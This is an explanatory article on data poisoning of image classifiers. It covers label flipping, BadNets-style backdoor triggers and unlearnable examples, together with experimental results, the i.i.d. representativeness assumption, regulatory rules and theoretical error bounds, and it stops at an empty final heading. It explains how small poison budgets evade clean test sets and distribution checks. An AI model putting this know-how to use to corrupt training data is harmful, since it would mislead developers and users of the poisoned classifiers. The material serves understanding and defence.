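# Data poisoning of image classifiers and the assumption that training data is representative

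## What data poisoning is, shown on a small image classifier

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Image classifiers are convenient for studying it. A classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", so its mistakes are easy to count, and anyone can look at the manipulated pictures and judge how well the manipulation is hidden. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace the first known attack to 2006, when attackers in a security study misled a program that derived signatures for detecting computer worms. Most work since then has dealt with images.

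### How a classifier learns from labelled images

An image classifier is trained on a collection of labeled images, called the training set. People usually assign the labels. The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given an image, it computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary, so the labels it returns are arbitrary too.

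Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the label in the training set. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. With training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and parameters $\theta$, training looks for

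$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

that is, the parameters with the lowest average loss. Course notes from Duke University call this empirical risk minimisation.

The formula includes no check on whether a label is true. A picture of a 3 with the label "8" enters the sum like any other image, and its loss is large if the classifier correctly identifies it as a 3. But the formula averages over all $N$ images, so each has only $1/N$ of the weight. An attacker with few images must therefore choose them well or tie the false label to a feature that unpoisoned images lack.

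A low loss on the training set does not prove that the classifier works, since it may have memorised the pictures. Developers therefore keep a test set of labelled images out of training and use it only for measurement. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Test time is the period after training, when the classifier labels new images. All of this assumes that the training images are representative of the images at test time. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, presents poisoning as a threat to that assumption.

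### Adversarial examples leave training alone

Poisoning is easy to confuse with a better-known attack, the adversarial example, which is a test image altered slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast method that computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. A change too small to see was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a picture.

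Standard networks still have this weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.78%, but its robust accuracy was 0%. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Networks hardened against such changes do better, with robust accuracies between 27% and 64% on the same test in *VanillaBench* (2026).

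In the formula above, someone making an adversarial example changes the image $x$ and leaves the parameters $\theta$ fixed. A poisoner changes the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ before training, so that ordinary training produces bad parameters. The classifier may then misclassify photographs that nobody has altered. The backdoor is a mixed case, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data.

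### Three kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues group poisoning attacks by the kind of failure the attacker wants to cause. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read handwritten digits on cheques.

- *Indiscriminate poisoning* raises the error on ordinary test images in general. The bank's classifier misreads more digits of every sort. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because a classifier that is wrong often enough is of no use to anyone.
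- *Targeted poisoning* makes one or a few chosen, unmodified test images come out wrong. The classifier misreads the amount on one particular cheque and handles the others as before.
- *Backdoor poisoning* ties a label to a pattern, the trigger. The classifier reads digits normally until a cheque carries, say, a small white mark in one corner, and then it returns "0" whatever the digit is.

Clean accuracy is a good test only for indiscriminate poisoning. A targeted attack changes the classifier's answer on a handful of images, which may not be in the test set, and a backdoor doesn't show up if no test image contains the trigger. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the label the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, they usually add the trigger to test images from outside the attacker's chosen class and count how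 many the classifier assigns to that class.

### What the attacker knows and can change

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the design of the classifier and its settings. This is rarely realistic, and researchers study it mainly as a worst case for testing defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. Much work falls in between. A common method is to train a stand-in classifier on similar data, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the real target. Cinà and colleagues also count knowledge of which test images the attacker wants misclassified, which earlier work had tended to leave implicit. An attack built around one test image is not expected to work on another, even one from the same class.

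Some attackers control only the labels and can use label flipping, which gives some images a wrong label without changing the images. Others control only the pixels, because experts or an automatic procedure assign the labels afterwards. They can attempt clean-label poisoning, which alters images so faintly that a human would still consider the labels correct. The simplest backdoors require control of both, since the attacker draws a trigger on an image and gives it a false label.

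The poison budget is the number of training images the attacker controls. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, define it as $B = \lfloor rN \rfloor$, where $r$ is the poison rate, $N$ is the number of training images, and the product is rounded down. Usually $r$ is small, but it can reach 100%. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that people who put photographs online could add faint noise to them so that nobody could train a useful model on the altered images. The noise brings an image's training loss close to zero in advance, so training has almost nothing to correct.

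A later version of the idea depends heavily on altering the whole training set. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered every CIFAR-10 training image, and the clean accuracy of a standard network fell from 94.66% to 9.41%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they altered only 90% of the images, the network reached 82.93%, close to the 82.64% reached by a network trained on just the unaltered 10%. The network learned almost nothing from the altered images, but they did not spoil what it learned from the others.

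### An experiment with digits and clothes

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran two simple attacks under identical conditions. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a classifier receives it as a list of 784 numbers. The researchers drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection, keeping each class's share the same as in the full collection.

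They trained three classifiers that predate the era of deep neural networks. Logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results for each label and turns the sums into probabilities. A linear support vector machine also uses weighted sums, but its loss penalises images that lie on the wrong side of a boundary between classes or too close to it. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, here 100, each of which applies a series of tests to single pixels.

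For the indiscriminate attack, Khan and Abusaqer picked 5, 10 or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. For the backdoor they picked images from outside class 0 at the same three rates, painted a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, and labelled them all as class 0. The recipe is that of BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Neither attack uses any knowledge of the classifier. After each manipulation they trained all three classifiers afresh and measured them on the clean test set. At a poison rate of 20% the results, in per cent, were these:

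| Images | Classifier | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, labels flipped | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
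| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100.00 |

An attacker who randomly flips a fifth of the labels does modest damage. Logistic regression loses about 7 points on MNIST, and the random forest loses less than 1. If a fifth of the 3s get a random wrong label, about 80% of them are still labelled "3", while each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2%. The right label is still by far the most common, so a method that pools many similar images can recover it, as the random forest probably does. Logistic regression has 7,850 parameters here, nearly one for every training image, so it has plenty of room to fit the false labels too. Vassilev and colleagues also note that label flipping may need a large share of the data before it makes a classifier useless. Carefully chosen flips could do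 more harm than random ones, but Khan and Abusaqer did not try any.

The backdoor attack succeeded on 96.67% to 100% of test images across all poisoning rates, classifiers and datasets. Success was lowest for logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST at a 5% poisoning rate, where the square caused the classifier to assign roughly 1,740 of 1,800 test images to class 0. Clean accuracy fell most for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST at a 20% rate, by 3.3 points. It fell by little more than 1 point at most in every other case, so a developer who looked only at the clean test set would have had little reason to suspect anything.

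The linear classifiers probably lose so little accuracy on ordinary digits because the trigger sits in a corner that is almost always black in MNIST. The weights on those nine pixels hardly affect an ordinary digit's score, so training can set them as high as the poisoned images require. The white square then adds the same large amount to the score for class 0, whatever digit fills the rest of the picture. A decision tree can get the same effect by testing whether one corner pixel is bright. Random flips can't be learned this way, because nothing in the image predicts which wrong label it will carry.

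Small differences in the table are unreliable. With 2,000 test images, chance alone shifts measured accuracy by half a percentage point to a point, and Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed for every experiment, so there are no repeated runs to average. The forest on Fashion-MNIST scored slightly higher with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, which can only be noise. The 7-point loss and the near-perfect backdoors are far too large to be noise.

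The experiment is also limited in other ways as evidence about modern systems. Khan and Abusaqer tested no deep networks, and their classifiers are weak by current standards, since deep networks read well over 99% of MNIST digits correctly. They call the backdoor a "targeted" attack, but they did not test targeted attacks in the sense used above, which try to get a single chosen, unmodified image misclassified. The backdoor is also easy to detect. Anyone who looked at the poisoned images would see the square, and at the 20% rate the falsely labelled images outnumber the genuine members of class 0 by nearly two to one, so counting the labels would reveal the attack.

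Backdoors need far fewer images. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set, and between 23 and 150 images in two other collections of photographs. They chose images that covered the variety of each collection, and their attack success rate averaged 96.30% across two types of trigger and the three collections.

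## How representative training data is assumed to be

Guarantees about trained classifiers depend on the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). In the university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) splits this assumption into two conditions: the labelled examples are i.i.d., and new examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Formally, there is a fixed but unknown probability distribution $p(X, Y)$ over pairs of an image $X$ and its correct label $Y$. The training set is $n$ independent draws from $p$, and each test image, with its correct label, is another draw from $p$.

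"Independent" means that the presence of one image makes no other image more or less likely. Ten frames from the same video would violate this. "Identically distributed" means that every image is drawn from the same distribution $p$. If 30% of photographs at test time show a night scene, each training image must have had a 30% chance of showing one. Nobody needs to know $p$, which is unknown for photographs.

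### What the assumption guarantees

Write $L(h)$ for the probability that a classifier $h$ mislabels a new image, and $\hat L(h, S)$ for the share of images in a sample $S$ that it mislabels. Suppose someone fixed $h$ before looking at $S$. Each image in $S$ then works like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $L(h)$, so on average $\hat L(h, S)$ equals $L(h)$. Any new image could just as well have landed in the sample in place of one that did. Only chance separates the two numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far:

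$$\mathbb{P}\left(\left|L(h) - \hat L(h, S)\right| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right) \le \delta.$$

For a test set of $n = 10{,}000$ images and a 5% risk of being wrong ($\delta = 0.05$), $\ln 40$ is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. A classifier that labels 94% of these images correctly therefore has an accuracy in use between about 92.6% and 95.4%, with 95% confidence. The margin grows to 4.3 points either way with 1,000 test images, and to 13.6 points with 100.

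This formula includes neither the size of the classifier nor its training set. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that the bound holds for any model, training algorithm and training data, as long as the test images are i.i.d. draws from the distribution that the classifier will face. A clean test set therefore measures the average error of a classifier trained on poisoned data as accurately as that of any other.

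Error on the training images is a weaker guide, because training selected the classifier to fit them. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts from a student's number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The program learns from a sample of $n$ out of $2n$ students. If it may use any rule, it can find one that fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are outside the sample, and for them the rule is only a guess, so the true error is at least one in four.

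A guarantee for a classifier picked from $M$ candidates must hold for all of them at once. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$L(h) \le \hat L(h, S) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin of error grows only with the logarithm of $M$, the number of candidate classifiers. A developer who compares 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 test images and keeps the best must allow for 2.2 percentage points of extra error, against 1.2 points for a single classifier. Training chooses among far more candidates. The logistic regression in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment has 7,850 parameters, which allow $2^{251{,}200}$ different classifiers when stored at 32 bits each. For 8,000 training images, the margin is then 330 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Sharper bounds count only candidates that behave differently, and they show that low training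 error carries over to new images when the sample is large relative to the variety of candidates. In practice, developers rely on the test set.

None of these results holds unless both conditions are met. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter, where its accuracy could drop dramatically. A poisoner can violate both conditions. The attacker chooses the poisoned images instead of drawing them from $p$, and designing them as a set or fitting them to the other training images also makes them dependent. How much of the guarantee remains depends on the share of the training data that is corrupted.

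### Three meanings of "representative"

People who call a data set representative often mean something looser than i.i.d. sampling. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses of the word. In survey statistics, a sample is representative if every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of being selected. In a second use, all relevant groups must appear in sufficient numbers, even if the collector has to oversample some of them. Epidemiologists often call a sample representative if it suits the particular question under study.

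The learning guarantee depends on known sampling probabilities. In the simplest case, an image is as likely to enter the training set as it is to appear at test time. If these probabilities differ but the collector knows them, weighting the images can correct for the difference. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) proves a related result for samples from a real, finite population. If a well-defined random procedure selects the sample and splits it, errors on the held-out part give a sound estimate of errors on the rest of the population, for any learning algorithm.

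*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examined the 32 papers that introduced new data sets at ICCV 2021, a leading computer-vision conference. Of these, 27 aimed to cover the variety in the population, and only 10 aimed to reproduce its proportions (a paper could do both). The two aims conflict, because adding images of a rare group distorts the proportions. CIFAR-10, for example, has as many images of frogs as of trucks, which gives good coverage but doesn't match the proportions in any real place.

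Coverage still matters because the guarantee concerns an average, which a small group hardly affects. Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five networks on HAM10000, a standard collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images in which lighter skin outnumbers darker skin by about 20 to 1. That ratio may well reflect the population the images came from. They tested the networks on 165 images from Bogotá. When ResNet-50 called a lesion malignant, it was right in 89.7% of cases on lighter skin and 48.4% on darker skin. Morales-Forero and colleagues interpreted this as a danger of missed cancers, but these percentages reflect false alarms. Missed cancers are measured by sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network finds, which was 88.6% on lighter skin and 78.9% on darker skin, a difference that was not statistically significant.

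The test images may also explain part of the gap in false alarms. The published percentages are consistent with about 19 malignant lesions among the 58 images of darker skin and at least 79 among the 107 of lighter skin. False alarms make up a larger share of positive results in a group where malignant lesions are rarer, even if the network treats both groups alike. With 58 images, Hoeffding's margin for a group's accuracy is almost 18 percentage points either way, so a developer who wants a guarantee for a group needs a large sample of that group.

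Some relevant cases never enter any sample. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners, who understood representativeness as coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely. One worked with vehicle fleet data, which lack the most severe crashes because those crashes destroy the car's recording hardware.

A poisoned data set can appear representative in the sense of coverage. The CIFAR-10 backdoor of Yang and colleagues uses twenty manipulated pictures among 50,000, which removes no group and barely changes the size of any class. But the attacker makes the probability of sampling each image unknown. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list "absence of selective forces" among the older meanings of a representative sample, meaning that nothing favours or blocks particular observations. A poisoner is a selective force, and a collector who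 takes images from the open web has no record of the sampling probabilities that would reveal one.

### Distribution shift without an attacker

The assumption ordinarily fails through distribution shift, an unintended difference between the distributions of training and test images. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides distribution shift into three types. In covariate shift, the images change, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner. In label shift, the classes become more or less common. In concept shift, the link between image and label changes, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease.

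Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, note that developers often ignore distribution shift by tacitly assuming that the training and deployment distributions are equal. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, write that changes in how images are acquired are the type of shift that affects performance most directly, and that models then fail without warning.

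Even a careful attempt to avoid shift can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, matched the search keywords within each class, and had two of their own graduate students do the work of the original paid labellers. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, had at least ten online workers judge each one, and kept 10,000, ten per class.

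They then ran classifiers published over a decade on the old and new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which had made deep learning popular in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. With 10,000 images, an exact calculation gives a margin of error of at most 1 point at 95% confidence and 2 points at 99.99%. Another possible explanation was that researchers had tuned classifiers on the public test images for years. This should have inflated the old scores of the newest classifiers most, but the ranking hardly changed, and the newest lost least. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have added the same amount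 to every classifier's drop.

Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that the new images came from a slightly different distribution. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates and removed wrong labels from each. The versions differed only in how many workers had agreed that an image showed its class. Accuracy was 11.8 percentage points below the original with average agreement of 73%, 3.2 points below with 85%, and 2.1 points above with 93%. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs from the same website therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. They could not say what made some of the photographs harder to classify.

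*LAION-C* (2025) comments that ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, should in theory not have differed from the original. The drop in accuracy persists in recent measurements. For *Fast and Useful* (2026), researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 500 real photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes, then tested it on images from the original collection and on four shifted test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes what the shifted sets contain.

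| Test images | Content | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs from the original collection | 77.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, similar procedure | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Non-photographic renditions, 19 of the classes | 30.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that standard classifiers find hard, 15 of the classes | 4.3 |

Accuracy falls by 11 points on ImageNet-V2, the same as in 2019. ImageNet-A overstates the problem, since its makers picked photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and other networks do better on it. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports accuracies on all 200 ImageNet-A classes of 18.68% for the small network DeiT-S, 47.31% for a version of CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, and 49.67% for the larger ViT-B. *LAION-C* cautions that researchers know less about how far models trained on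 web-scale collections generalise. Such a collection probably already includes sketches and paintings, so a test set of sketches may not be a shift for these models.

Training images can be unrepresentative even when they are generated specifically for the task. *Fast and Useful* also reports that a classifier trained only on pictures from the image generator FLUX.2-klein, for the same 100 classes, labelled 17.1% of the real photographs correctly.

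### Representative data in law and aviation guidance

European regulators have written the assumption into their rules. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, phases in duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 10 covers data, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the recital that explains it. Under this recital, the data sets used to train, validate and test a system, including their labels, should be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. They should also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

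This wording is closer to coverage and fitness for purpose than to known sampling probabilities, and it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) applies Article 10(3) and 10(4) to the choice of test set and argues that the test images must match the distribution of actual use, because otherwise the scores do not indicate real performance. Choosing a test set is also a value judgement, since a score may be unreliable for any group with few test images.

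Article 10 applies whether or not anyone attacks a data set. Article 15(5) covers attacks. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning"), but prescribes no particular test. A provider could therefore meet a reasonable reading of Article 10 with a well-balanced data set and still have done nothing about poisoning.

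The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines representative data as data that follow the distribution prescribed for the system's inputs, which is closer to the statistical meaning. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe EASA's guidance in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. The guidance starts from the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. Developers must state their requirements for the completeness and representativeness of all data sets and be able to trace where the data came from. The guidance also addresses the independence of the data sets from one another and requires a final check that the test data cover the whole domain. It proposes statistical tests but gives no numerical thresholds.

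Stefani and colleagues worked out a way to apply this to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. For each parameter, such as distance or speed, they divide the range into bins and compare the prescribed shares $P$ with the observed shares $Q$. The chi-squared test, which EASA names, proved unsuitable for data sets as large as theirs. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is zero when the shares agree and grows as they separate:

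$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

On their scale, a value below 0.05 is strong evidence that the data are representative, and a value of 0.5 or above puts that claim at risk.

A comparison of this kind would rarely reveal an attacker, and it was not designed to. Suppose the honest data match $P$ exactly and an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data set. However the attacker distributes the poison, each bin's share of the data set, $Q(x)$, is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P(x)$. No ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ can therefore exceed $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the divergence is at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.01 for a poison rate of 1%. The divergence cannot reach 0.05 until the attacker controls about 4.9% of the data, whereas Yang and colleagues needed 0.04% for their CIFAR-10 backdoor.

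### Why a good test score does not rule out poisoning

If the test set is clean, Hoeffding's bound still holds for a poisoned classifier, and the average error measured on that set is accurate to within the stated margin. Targeted and backdoor poisoning succeed because the images the attacker wants misclassified contribute almost nothing to that average. Detavernier and De Bock similarly point out that, in high-risk uses, a user who knows a classifier is right 99% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular prediction is among the 1% that are wrong.

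A targeted attack on one image lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points if that image is among 10,000 test images, while the margin of error is 1.4 points either way. A larger test set narrows that margin but also reduces the attack's effect on accuracy.

A clean test set does not reveal a backdoor for a different reason. It measures error under $p$, which gives practically no probability to images with the trigger. The attacker creates those images later, and they follow their own distribution. The developer has no sample from that distribution and so cannot bound the error on it. A model can have 94% accuracy on clean images and still misclassify every image with the trigger. Cinà and colleagues discuss customers who send their data to an outside company for training. A malicious company must return a model accurate enough to pass the customer's validation, so it designs the attack to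 keep clean accuracy high.

So far the test set has been clean. But developers often create one by randomly splitting a single pool of images, which leaves poisoned images in both the training and test sets. If 600 of 60,000 images carry a trigger and a false label, and 10,000 are set aside for testing, about 100 of those 10,000 will be poisoned. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels 94% of the clean test images correctly. It also gives the 100 poisoned images the attacker's label, which matches their recorded label, so it scores 94.06%. A classifier without the backdoor that is equally accurate on clean images gives the poisoned images other labels, which are counted as errors, so it scores 93.06%. A developer who compares the two scores will pick the backdoored classifier.

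Random label flips instead make a classifier's measured accuracy too low. If someone has flipped a fifth of the labels in the whole pool, a classifier that classifies 94% of images correctly scores only about 75%, because the test counts its correct answers as wrong wherever the label is false.

A random split also puts images from the same sources in both the training and test sets. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of web images for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, has 9,761 scored test images, and all but 4 come from a website that also supplied labelled training images. The paper points out that such a test set cannot measure how well a classifier does on new websites. For the same reason, it offers no independent check on a source that supplies manipulated images.

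Li and colleagues built a tool that estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled images from the classifier's confidence, after calibrating that confidence on labelled images from the original source. They designed it for natural shift and tested it in 6,572 settings. It would probably overestimate a backdoored classifier's accuracy on images containing the trigger, because training rewards high confidence in the attacker's label on those images.

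Fresh test images from a source that the attacker cannot reach restore the guarantee about average error, and they can expose indiscriminate poisoning if it does enough damage. The developer must still know what accuracy to expect, because a similar drop can occur without poisoning. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST when they flipped a fifth of the training labels. Widely used networks lost 8 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, although Recht and colleagues had tried to match the original test set and nobody had tampered with the training data.

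## How much harm a small corrupted share can do in theory

Learning theory can replace the i.i.d. assumption with a weaker one, in which a share $1-\eta$ of the training examples comes from the true distribution and an attacker chooses the remaining share $\eta$. Theorists then look for the lowest error that any training method can guarantee, whatever the attacker chooses. The test images still come from the true distribution, unaltered, so the results cover indiscriminate and targeted poisoning but not backdoors.

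Most of this work extends Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. There are two labels, say "cat" and "dog", and an unknown rule gives every image its true label. The rule belongs to a known class, for example all rules that add up weighted pixels and compare the sum with a threshold. A training method succeeds if, for any rule in the class and any distribution of images, it very probably returns a classifier whose error is below a chosen limit. If the class is not too rich, enough data brings the error as close to zero as anyone likes, but an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data can prevent that.

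### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Under malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is independently clean with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ the attacker may insert any image with any label instead. This is close to the situation of someone who uploads pictures for a collector to find. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole clean training set, then chooses about a share $\eta$ of the examples and replaces them at will. The attacker can therefore also remove chosen clean images, much like someone who can edit a finished collection. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that nasty noise is at least as hard to learn from as malicious noise.

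Label flips at random positions are far less harmful. Suppose chance flips each label with probability $\eta$, and a classifier has true error $R$. It disagrees with a recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The rate of disagreement is therefore

$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a better classifier still disagrees less with the labels, so the flips only make the differences between classifiers harder to detect and do not change which one looks best. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a sufficient number of training examples that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 1.04 for 1% of flips and 2.8 for 20%. The number grows no faster if an attacker decides whether to flip the label at each of the random positions, because most copies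 of any image still carry the true label. An attacker does lasting harm by concentrating the corrupted examples on particular images.

### Two truths that produce the same data

Kearns and Li showed in 1993 how much harm such concentration can do under malicious noise. Diochnos presents their argument with only two possible pictures, $u$ and $v$, and two labeling rules, either of which could be correct. Both rules label $u$ a cat, but one labels $v$ a cat and the other labels it a dog. Suppose $v$ makes up one in 99 of all images and the attacker controls 1% of the training set. Whenever chance gives the attacker an example to corrupt, the attacker inserts $v$ with the false label.

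A training set of 10,000 examples then contains, on average, 100 from the attacker, all showing $v$ with the false label. One in 99 of the 9,900 clean examples also shows $v$, which gives 100 copies with the true label. The developer sees 9,800 copies of $u$ and an even split of labels on $v$, whichever rule is true. More data multiplies these numbers but leaves the split even. A classifier that always gives $v$ the same label is wrong about it under one of the two rules, and its error is then 1/99, or 1.01%. In general, the split is even when the share $\varepsilon$ of all images that show $v$ satisfies $(1-\eta)\varepsilon = \eta$, so the unavoidable error is $\varepsilon = \eta/(1-\eta)$.

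If the developer has enough data and picks the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training examples, an attacker who corrupts a share $\eta$ of the training set cannot force an error rate above $\eta/(1-\eta)$. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the set. Even if all those disagreements fall on clean examples, which make up $1-\eta$ of the set, the chosen rule is wrong about at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$ of them.

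Under nasty noise, the unavoidable error rises to $2\eta$. Suppose $v$ makes up 2% of all images, so that 200 of 10,000 training examples show it. The attacker relabels 100 of them, and the labels on $v$ are again evenly split. Choosing the rule in the same way achieves this limit too, because the chosen rule disagrees with at most a share $\eta$ of the altered set, and the altered set differs from the clean one in at most another $\eta$, so the rule disagrees with at most $2\eta$ of the clean set.

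An attacker who controls 1% of the training data can add at most about two percentage points to the average error. This limit applies when the developer can search the whole class of rules for the best one, which is often too slow in practice.

### What a randomised classifier gains

Both lower bounds assume that the classifier must always give $v$ the same label. A randomised classifier may instead label $v$ a cat half the time, which makes it wrong about $v$ half the time under either rule. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out the best possible error for such classifiers. The figures below assume enough training data and $\eta = 1\%$.

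| Attacker | Best deterministic error | At 1% | Best randomised error | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 1.01% | $\frac{1}{2}\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ | 0.51% |
| Nasty noise | $2\eta$ | 2% | $1.5\,\eta$ | 1.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of images known | $2\eta$ | 2% | $\eta$ | 1% |

The result for malicious noise settles a question that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open in 1999. They proved that no method can do better than half the deterministic error, but with a reasonable amount of data they could reach only six sevenths of it. Blanc's method builds a weighted collection of rules from the class. To label an image, it returns the majority vote of seven randomly drawn rules with probability 16/19, and the answer of a single rule otherwise.

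Guessing helps less against nasty noise because the attacker can also hide an image. Suppose pictures $A$ and $B$ each make up 1% of all images, and the remaining 98% consists of thousands of pictures that each appear about once in the training set. The attacker turns all but one of the 100 copies of $B$ into copies of $A$ with the false label, and gives the last copy of $B$ a false label too. The labels on $A$ are now split almost evenly, so guessing gets $A$ wrong half the time, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate. $B$ now looks like any other picture that appears once, so the developer has no reason to distrust its label in particular. The classifier gets $B$ wrong every time, which adds another percentage point.

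A developer who knew that $B$ should make up 1% of the images would notice that it had almost vanished. Blanc shows that a large enough sample of trustworthy unlabelled images can tell the developer this and lowers the best error to $\eta$. Unlabelled images are usually cheap, but the developer must be sure that the attacker could not tamper with them.

Classifiers that always give the same answer for a given picture can also benefit from randomness. If no single picture makes up a noticeable share of the data, a developer can draw each picture's label at random once and keep it, with almost the same error as drawing a new label each time. Most photograph collections contain few exact repeats, so the limits for deterministic classifiers are probably too pessimistic for them.

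### An attacker who knows the test image

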